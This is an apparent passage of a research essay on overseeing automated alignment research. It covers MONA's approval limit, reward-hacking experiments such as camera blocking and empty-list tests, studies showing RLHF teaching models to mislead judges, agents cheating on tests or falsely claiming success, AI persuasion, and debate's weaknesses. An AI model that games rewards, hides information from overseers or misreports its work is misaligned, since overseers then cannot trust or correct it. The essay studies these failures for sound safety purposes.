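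Some people hope for something more ambitious than assessing one model after another. One commenter imagines AI researchers building a complete theory of alignment, with new concepts and formal methods, and doubts that the paper's criticism applies to such a theory. It would apply at least in part, because somebody would still have to decide whether the theory describes the model they are about to build.

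Irving and Pfau are putting more effort into theory. In June 2026 they helped found a nonprofit. Its launch post, *Sequent*, says the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They plan to automate much of their own research and expect theory to help them choose which directions to pursue. The nonprofit has since been renamed and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, according to an updated version of the post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The 2025 post on Anthropic's blog takes the opposite view of theory, at least in the short term. It says researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough to predict reliably whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed.

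*Automation collapse*, an earlier discussion of automated safety research, tentatively argues for keeping more of the work under human control. If developers had a good argument that they could recognise correct work from an automated system, the same argument might also apply to a more limited system that is easier to analyse because people define more of its structure. Nobody had developed such an argument well enough to test this idea on it.

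## What the approval limit adds and what it costs

An approval limit is one way to keep more of the research under human control. Farquhar and colleagues studied such a limit by proving a theorem about the incentives of an agent trained with MONA and testing the method in situations where cheating is rewarded.

### What the theorem rules out

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each action, situation and reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if the agent could get more reward by controlling it. The agent can have this incentive only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximise.

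Let $a_i$ be the action at step $i$ and $s_i$ the situation it directly leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the agent maximise all the rewards still to come, so for every later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control everything that happens after its action. MONA trains the action at step $i$ only on the immediate reward and the approval reward, which leaves two short paths:

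$$a_i \to s_i \to r^{I}_i \qquad\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^{A}_i$$

By Theorem 3.1, when a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over $s_i$, $r^{I}_i$ and $r^{A}_i$, but not over any later situation or reward.

Training under MONA therefore does not encourage an AI to rig the design of an honesty test so that next month's results look good. The AI still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater think that an action will lead to good outcomes.

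If the overseer judges a whole paper in one step, this incentive applies to everything in it. Writing a persuasive paper with a wrong conclusion is then single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent.

The theorem also describes what training encourages, which is not always what the agent does. A model might already have a long-term aim from earlier training. An agent might happen to take the first step of a hack because that step earns approval for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

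### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent, the small language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short Python problems in two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests for a program. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but was not told to consider whether the tests covered the problem well. The agent then wrote the program and was rewarded according to the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers measured the programs' real quality with ten to twenty reliable tests per problem that they had kept out of training.

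The score for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. An agent trained on the total could lose its whole score for writing tests and still get a higher total if its program passed more than an extra tenth of the tests.

In one problem, the task was to write a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning repeatedly wrote tests with an empty list as the input, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward on average, but MONA produced better programs according to the reliable tests. The two methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted as reward for writing the tests.

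Filan asked Lindner why MONA didn't lead to easy tests as well, since a test with an empty list is correct and very short. Lindner replied that the model didn't tend to write such tests at the start. The scoring model also probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

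The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect the hack, but it helps a great deal if they rate its first step slightly below an honest alternative. Lindner expects that overseers normally will, because the first step of a hack usually looks strange. In research, though, it may look ordinary.

The programming task also allowed a single-step hack, in which the program just lists the expected answer to each test. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that the team penalized long programs to prevent it.

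Another experiment tested longer plans in a toy world, a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two. Each box earns 1 point and every other move loses 0.01 points, so the second box makes up for a hundred ordinary moves.

Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a policy that already did the task as intended, scoring each move by that policy's expected performance afterwards. With this perfect approval, an agent optimised over one move at a time learned to push in a single box. Agents optimised over more moves were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning lengths gave good performance without hacking.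 In a later check, MONA's developers started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped this behaviour.

An overseer of new research doesn't have a policy that already gives the right answer. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, therefore replaced the perfect approval with learned approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained one model to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares the best result with figures from the MONA team's released data.

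| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also rarely completed the task. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. It is unclear whether longer training would produce the intended behaviour or the hack. Heath's method also needs examples of hacking to learn from, so someone must already be able to recognise the hack.

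### When results leak into the approval

The theorem assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If it does, the diagram gains a path from the action through later situations to the approval:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to r^{A}_i$$

The agent then has an incentive to control those situations again. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in one of their test environments. After the agent's first step, a second model that was not being trained finished the task, and they used the final score as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide forbidden information in its first step in a form the second model would act on, and multi-step hacking returned.

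They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to designing an honesty test.

| How the overseer scores the design | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict whether it would help them finish the project themselves | They reject designs they couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful it will be if the AI carries on | They miss whatever they can't foresee |
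| Ask a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may see that a trick will score well and not mention the trick |
| Finish the project themselves and use the result | The AI may steer them into completing a hack |
| Let the AI finish it in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Let the AI finish it in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

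Better forecasts can make approval less safe. If a market correctly predicts that an easy test will produce an impressive result, the overseer may reward the easy test without learning why it looked promising.

### Ngo's objection and Lindner's reply

Expected results can still influence training, because an overseer decides whether to approve a step by imagining what will follow and whether they would like it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), and Filan put it to Lindner. If the overseer misjudges the imagined outcome, they reward the start of a bad plan, even though training covers only one step. For example, an AI might write the first paragraph of a book that will turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer foresees that the book will sell well, doesn't recognise the propaganda, and approves the paragraph.

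Lindner accepted that the policy with the highest possible approval might carry out such a plan. But training changes an existing model gradually, strengthening the small changes that earn more reward, and he thinks this is much less likely to lead to a multi-step hack when early steps get no reward for later success.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic case. An AI happens to make a chemical that leaves the overseer slightly dazed and happy. The overseer foresees approving of the chemical later, and so approves of it now. Each slightly stronger version then gets more approval, so small changes are enough to produce the hack. Lindner couldn't say why the hack would fail in this story, but he doubted that such situations are common.

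They agreed that MONA fails when the overseer foresees a plan's good result but misses the trick behind it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to prefer the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner accepted that the failure could happen with a prediction market but had trouble thinking of other convincing cases.

In research, an overseer may well foresee that a plan will succeed without seeing why. For example, an experienced overseer may approve a certain kind of honesty test because it usually gives clear results that other scientists accept, without realising that the results are clear because the test is easy to pass. Filan also worries about an AI that hands its task to another optimiser, which the overseer expects to reach its target in some way they can't predict. An AI researcher would do this if it proposed training a second model to score well on honesty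 tests. Lindner said that approval signals have to avoid this kind of mistake, and that his team had no general method for doing so.

### One project in five steps

Suppose the AI behind the honesty paper divides its project into five steps, and the overseer scores each step before the next one begins.

Suppose an AI system starts with the hypothesis that a certain training method will keep a model honest. The overseer can't yet know whether this is true, but can judge whether it is plausible, whether an experiment could test it, and how useful the answer would be. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the system to propose whatever hypotheses most often led to approved papers, including those that are easy to argue for. MONA instead trains it to propose hypotheses that overseers consider worth testing.

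The overseer can foresee the most when the AI proposes an experimental design. They can ask in advance what each possible result would mean, such as whether a pass would show that the model is honest or only that it recognised the test. They can then insist on changes until the results would distinguish the two. They will still miss a problem that nobody has thought of, like the one in Wentworth's neurotransmitter example. MONA probably helps most with experimental designs, because the AI has nothing to gain later from a flattering test.

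During the run, the overseer can check that the code follows the approved design, but they can't predict the results. A run involves many small decisions, such as when to stop and which failed attempts to discard. If the AI looks at partial results before making these decisions, the run consists of several steps, and a reward for the final result would bring back multi-step reward hacking. Before the run starts, the overseer can reduce this danger by approving rules for when to stop and what to discard.

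The overseer can see the results by the time the AI interprets them. If the model's answers were truthful in 98 percent of the tests, the overseer can confirm that figure and compare the AI's explanation with other explanations. The overseer also has to predict whether the explanation will hold for the stronger model.

When the AI writes the paper, the overseer only has to decide whether to approve what they read, with no further steps to forecast. The AI can still earn approval by leaving out a doubt or stating its claim about the stronger model too confidently.

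This division gives some protection against persuasive errors. The most convincing false paper would probably rest on experiments chosen to support it, and MONA removes the training pressure to choose them that way. A misleading account of a fair experiment is easier to catch, because the overseer can compare it with the approved design and the raw results. But that comparison can only check claims about the models in the experiment. The overseer must rely on their own judgement alone to assess the claim about the stronger model, which appears in the interpretation and the write-up.

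### Using results without training on them

Carlsmith wants to begin with testable research because experiments correct people's mistakes. Under MONA, the AI's reward for designing an experiment doesn't depend on the results, so the results don't correct the AI directly.

Suppose the overseer approves a design that lacks an important control, and the results are worthless. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the low final reward back to the design. After enough failures, the AI might learn to include the control even if nobody understood why it helped. With MONA, the overseer has to work out what went wrong and give less approval to similar designs in future projects. The AI therefore learns more slowly and never learns lessons that its overseers miss.

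Learning through the overseer can also lead to the AI being rewarded for results again. This happens when the overseer approves more designs of a certain kind only because they tend to end well. An overseer who understands why a control matters can instead judge the next design on its merits.

Under MONA, developers can still use results to decide which papers to believe. They can wait for other researchers to repeat the experiments and reject papers whose results don't hold up, as long as the outcome doesn't affect the AI's reward. In the earlier example, overseers approved 18 sound papers and 24 unsound ones. If repeating the experiments led developers to reject half of the unsound papers and none of the sound ones, 60 percent of the remaining papers would be sound, up from 43 percent.

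Also training the AI on these verdicts might improve its research by teaching it which methods work. But the AI could also learn which flaws other laboratories miss when they repeat an experiment. Developers who keep the verdicts out of training give up some of the possible improvement to keep an independent check.

Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommends that when an AI is operating a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of an action before scoring it. This prevents some silly mistakes, and the agent can recover from others. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the AI should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step. Shah thinks the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

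This advice doesn't carry over well to experimental design, because a weak test can make the immediate result look good. The overseer should score the design before the experiment starts. They can still approve a better experiment afterwards, but they have no reason to if a flaw in the first one produced a convincing result.

### Good ideas that overseers can't follow

In return for this protection, the developer gets an AI that doesn't learn good strategies its overseers can't follow. The AI can still do better than the overseers themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a case in which the approval for a step equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect afterwards. The agent then chooses

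$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v_{\pi}(s')\right] \right)$$

where $\pi$ is the expert's policy, $s'$ is the situation after action $a$, and $v_{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward the expert would go on to collect from there. At every step the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over next. From any starting point, it can expect at least as much reward as the expert. An AI researcher of this kind would choose the experiment from which an expert could learn most, even if the expert would never have thought of it.

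However, the proof is about reward. If the reward for a project is the overseers' approval of the final paper, an AI that outperforms the expert may be better only at getting papers approved.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks Move 37 makes the loss from requiring human approval look larger than it is. Lee Sedol took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators seemed to understand it fairly quickly. Some opening moves discovered by AI are better examples, because they look bad until somebody plays about ten moves further, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval, to see how far it would surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA could reach a level well above human play if the approval was good enough.

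He is similarly hopeful about research. He often tells students that a proposal is a great idea even though he wouldn't have come up with it, so he expects his feedback could train an AI to do much better research than he does. He claims only that such an AI could be good enough for tasks such as automating alignment research, not that it would match the best that training on outcomes could produce. His experience is encouraging, but it comes from students, not from an AI trained on his approval.

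The drawbacks of the approval limit also depend on the length of a step. Lindner told Filan that an overseer might let an AI work for an hour and judge its approach, whereas in ordinary training it would work for a day and be judged on the result. He would choose the longest step in which the AI can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. Producing the approval is also expensive, and he thought this expense would probably outweigh any savings in computing power from MONA.

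Developers can also let the agent optimise over several steps, which usually makes it more capable and gives it more room to hack. Farquhar and colleagues show that this isn't always true. For example, an agent might choose between an upper path with rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and a lower path with rewards of −1, then 10, then −100. If it looks one reward ahead, it takes the upper path and ends with 91, but if it looks two rewards ahead, it takes the lower path and ends with −91.

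### Whether safety research needs this protection

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended better monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems improved, because ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an AI to hide its misbehaviour from a monitor. They compared this to weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive.

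In an online discussion with a developer of MONA, one safety researcher guessed that the typical AI that companies use to speed up safety work twentyfold won't yet have long-term reward hacking that people can't see. If people can see the hacking, the researcher expects developers to turn to short-sighted training anyway. The researcher would therefore work on other protections, such as using weaker models where possible, unless MONA had very small drawbacks or somebody found good evidence of invisible hacking with catastrophic consequences.

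The developer replied that people can notice MONA's benefits without first noticing the problem. A programming AI might learn to leave out error checks so that its code runs faster. When the code fails months later, its users may conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. If they also tried an AI trained with MONA, they would see its code fail less often. The developer added that a first attempt at MONA will probably go badly unless people have already practised giving approval, which is a reason to start before the problem is obvious.

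In the programming example, later failures show which AI did better work. Developers could compare AIs that do research in the same way, by counting how many of each AI's experimental results other laboratories fail to reproduce. This wouldn't cover claims about a model that nobody has built yet.

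## Whether overseers can tell sound research from persuasive research

Practice at giving approval helps only if overseers can learn to tell good work from bad. Several groups have measured how well people do this, mostly on tasks much easier than alignment research. For the honesty paper, the most important figure is how often people approve incorrect work.

### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on human approval makes its errors harder to see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, a second model, called the reward model, usually learns to predict them and scores the answers instead.

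In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew which answers were right from readers who had no time limit, and which programs were right from an average of 34 tests per program.

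| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | All judgements that were wrong before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more correct. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse.

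The increases are close to the one in the earlier invented example, in which training raised the approval rate for unsound papers from 30 to 60 percent. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment had serious flaws. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage, so its scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but could not be based on whether the answer was right.

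Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with a newer model, gave it full passages and let it reason before answering. Training then raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 percent, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where they found milder versions of the same fault. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and dispute only how much the original experiment shows about ordinary training.

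Their criticism makes the result less worrying for work that a grader can check. It is less reassuring for the honesty paper, because an overseer judging the paper's claim about the stronger model is much like a reward model that wasn't given the passage. Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on the correct answers, and it improved at the task and misled people far less often. Both results suggest that a model learns to do better work if its reward depends on correctness, and otherwise learns to persuade.

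In another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both satisfaction with a model's responses and the model's use of misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses got the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This is weaker evidence about overseers, because someone can be satisfied with an answer without believing everything in it.

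### Persuasion by volume

AI systems can also persuade people without being trained on those people's particular weaknesses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of these, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

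The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn performance bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, reduced its advantage but didn't remove it.

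The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

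These people's situation differed from an overseer's. They were online volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with no data to examine and nobody arguing the other side. A policy proposal also has no correct answer, so changing one's mind about it isn't necessarily a mistake. An overseer could spend weeks on the honesty paper, repeat its experiments and ask colleagues to look for flaws. Expertise might help too, although the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less).

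The AI's effect also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. A developer who waits before acting on a persuasive paper might therefore lose some of their misplaced confidence, but they would have to wait before building the model.

The result about volume is probably the most useful one for an approval limit. A research AI can attach 40 supporting arguments to a conclusion, and an overseer may be impressed by the number without checking many of them. The overseer could reduce this advantage by refusing to read more than a few pages per step. But a short paper can also be wrong, and a strict length limit might exclude the details that would reveal the mistake.

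### Two AI papers that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined how experts judge real research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about how far people can control the characters that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it learned from. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for the conference.

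The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got 2 and the other got 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the interesting ideas within hours, and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

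This is encouraging for Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it. The reviewers easily saw that the work was bad, and the agents had reported their failed experiments openly. But the reviewers were unusually well prepared, because they had spent months on the same questions. An overseer would rarely have this advantage, since there is little reason to give an AI a question that people have already answered.

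Two rejections are also very weak evidence of how often reviewers would approve bad work. A reviewer who approves half of all unsound papers has a 25 percent chance of rejecting two in a row. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, both of which make rejection more likely. Nobody had trained the agents on these reviewers' approval, so the papers contained the mistakes an AI makes without that training, not the ones that remain after thousands of rounds of feedback.

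The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A separate AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were bad.

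Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced much the same failures. The two cases are therefore some evidence about what AI agents could do in mid-2026. As evidence about overseers, they cover only papers whose faults an expert could see, not papers good enough to mislead the expert.

The project also included a small test of forecasting, a skill MONA's overseers need. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, and seven of eleven expected them to select favourable results, but neither happened to any important extent. These predictions were about whole projects, and an overseer who sees each proposed step might do better.

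### False claims of success

AI agents are not always so open about failure. Bowkis and colleagues quote figures on this that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of its attempts. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, as evidence that models oversell incomplete work.

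Impossible tasks are a good test because the experimenters know that any claim of success is false. In real research, nobody knows which projects are impossible. Suppose an AI completes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29 percent of the impossible ones. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible, it reports about 86 successes, of which about 6 are false. If 80 are impossible, it reports about 43, of which about 23 are false. The same tendency to overclaim makes reported successes much less reliable in a field where most ideas don't work, which may well be true of alignment.

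Overseers can often catch these claims today by running the program or reading the agent's notes. Developers can also use such tasks to measure overclaiming and try to reduce it. This would help, but the AI would still make sincere mistakes. An AI that exaggerates tends to do so on easy tasks too, where people notice, but an honest AI that is not good enough at hard research may give no such warning, and its honest reports may make people trust it more.

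### How debate is meant to help

The results so far mostly concern people judging alone. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. During training, the winner gets the reward, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. For the honesty paper, one AI could argue that the training method will work on the stronger model and the other that it won't.

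Under the debate proposal, the judge only has to recognise a flaw that a debater points out. In a long argument, the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step that the judge can decide. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one AI that argues for a given answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary approval, where an AI submits a paper and nobody argues against it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested both methods with models of different strengths. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed with a stronger consultant more often whether or not it was right, so their accuracy fell. Debates between stronger models, however, helped weaker judges.

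The debaters in that experiment had real knowledge to pass on because they could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and that text determined who was right. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates without hidden information in the same year, judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered directly. Alignment research is closer to the second case. A more capable AI may notice things in the evidence that the overseer misses, but it has no hidden text describing how the stronger model will behave.

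### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment without hidden texts, with 507 human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge picked the statement they thought was true, read a short exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

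| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate, about 16 points, was statistically significant, while consultancy made no significant difference. Debate looks somewhat less impressive if one compares only the final scores, which were about 9 points apart, because the debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time still gets more than two questions in five wrong.

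Judges were more accurate when they felt sure. When people who had read a debate, alone or as part of a group, put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75 percent of the time. Only about 28 percent of the judgements were that confident. An overseer who can reject most papers could approve only the ones they feel sure about, but a quarter of the judges' confident answers were wrong.

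Combining judgements helped more than discussing them. Judges who read the debates and then talked in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues suggest improving human judgement by choosing and training judges, designing better interfaces, and using structured group methods, but they doubt these measures will be enough for the hardest tasks. Carro and colleagues' results are consistent with that doubt, though their judges were members of the public, not trained overseers.

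Debate has done better on COVID-19, a more familiar subject on which debaters can cite direct evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with biased views about the disease judged factual claims about it correctly 70.1 percent of the time with the help of debate.

Debaters can also exploit their judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used a biased argument in 196 of the trials that judges explained in their own words. The judges sided with that debater in 121 of these (62 percent). Judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although the sample was too small to be sure. If this holds for research, overseers would judge the honesty paper's measurements more reliably than its argument about the stronger model.

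Carro and colleagues' debaters only followed instructions and had not been trained to win, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after an AI has learned what a particular group of judges finds convincing.

### AI judges and trained debaters

To save human time, developers may let a weaker AI, which they have more reason to trust, judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models, and the results were much less consistent than with human judges.

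When the judge models answered without any added beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that change could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than guessing. Some of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to help. Tests that use questions with known answers have this limit because a model may have read the answers in training.

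In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up during discussion in 25.8 percent of cases, compared with 17.7 percent for a judge who alone held the wrong view. Requiring these panels to agree lowered their accuracy. The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models, and in panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. A developer should therefore not expect copies of its best model to correct one another on a review board.

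Training can improve debaters but also teach them to cheat. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues have one model propose a solution to a problem, another criticise it, the first reply, and an AI judge decide. They describe their results as the first evidence that training through debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They also mention an experiment on mathematical reasoning by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

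This is the most direct evidence that debate could reduce single-step reward hacking, which MONA leaves in place. A developer could combine debate with MONA, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend, by having one AI criticise each proposed step before the overseer scores it. But experimenters can count hacks only if they have another way to tell that a solution is bad.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

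Debate can also fail when judges are careful and unbiased. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that contain a flaw nobody can locate. When a dishonest debater uses one to support a false conclusion, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the step that fails, so the judge has nothing specific to reject.

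For example, an argument that the honesty method will work might have 100 steps, each of which has an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The judge can examine any one of them and find it almost certainly correct. But the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

The judge could distrust every long argument, but then honest debaters would also lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish, as it often does in science.

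In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the two then examine that smaller claim in the same way. The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the example, it can correctly answer "99 percent" for every step, and the overall claim no longer looks convincing.

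Their proof that an honest AI can succeed assumes that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The argument with 100 steps isn't stable, because it has about a 37 percent chance of being right if each step is 99 percent likely to be right, and about a 90 percent chance if each step is 99.9 percent likely. Few people judging a step in a research paper can tell whether it is 99 or 99.9 percent likely to be right.

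A prover with a true claim must therefore find an argument with fewer weak points, or several arguments that support one another. It is unclear whether there would be such an argument for the honesty method, even if the method worked. The multiplication also assumes that steps fail independently, but in real research they often fail together, as in the example of the ten papers with a shared assumption.

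### Overseeing much stronger systems

Even a method that works today could fail as AI systems get further ahead of the people who judge them. In 2025, Engels and colleagues measured this with four games between an overseer and a stronger system: the deception game Mafia, debate, a game about hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where the expected score of a player rated $d$ points below the opponent is

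$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the available points. The relation between general ability and success varied across the four oversight games, and for the same gap in ability between overseer and system, overseers succeeded most often in debate. But their success fell in all four games as the system became stronger, according to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

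A developer can try to keep the gap between overseer and system small by using each generation of AI to oversee the next, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but this adds more steps that can fail. If each of ten generations has an independent 95 percent chance of correctly overseeing the next, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Covering the same overall gap in 20 smaller steps improves those odds only if each step has a success rate above about 97.5 percent.

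The games have rules and a winner, so an experimenter can tell whether the overseer found the flaw in the code and measure how quickly oversight gets worse. Alignment research has no comparable score, so experimenters can't measure oversight of it in the same way.

### Research without an answer key

Most of the experiments on accuracy used questions with known answers. Readers without a time limit had answered the questions about passages, tests had shown which programs worked, and Carro and colleagues had written one true and one false statement for each debate. Such questions are useful for comparing methods, and Carlsmith's proposed tests, which use planted errors and recent discoveries, would extend this approach to harder material.

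Known answers are rare in conceptual research, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using expert judgment as the standard, on tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. Researchers could then measure whether debate or another method brings non-experts closer to the experts' verdict. This works as long as the experts are right, or at least agree with one another.

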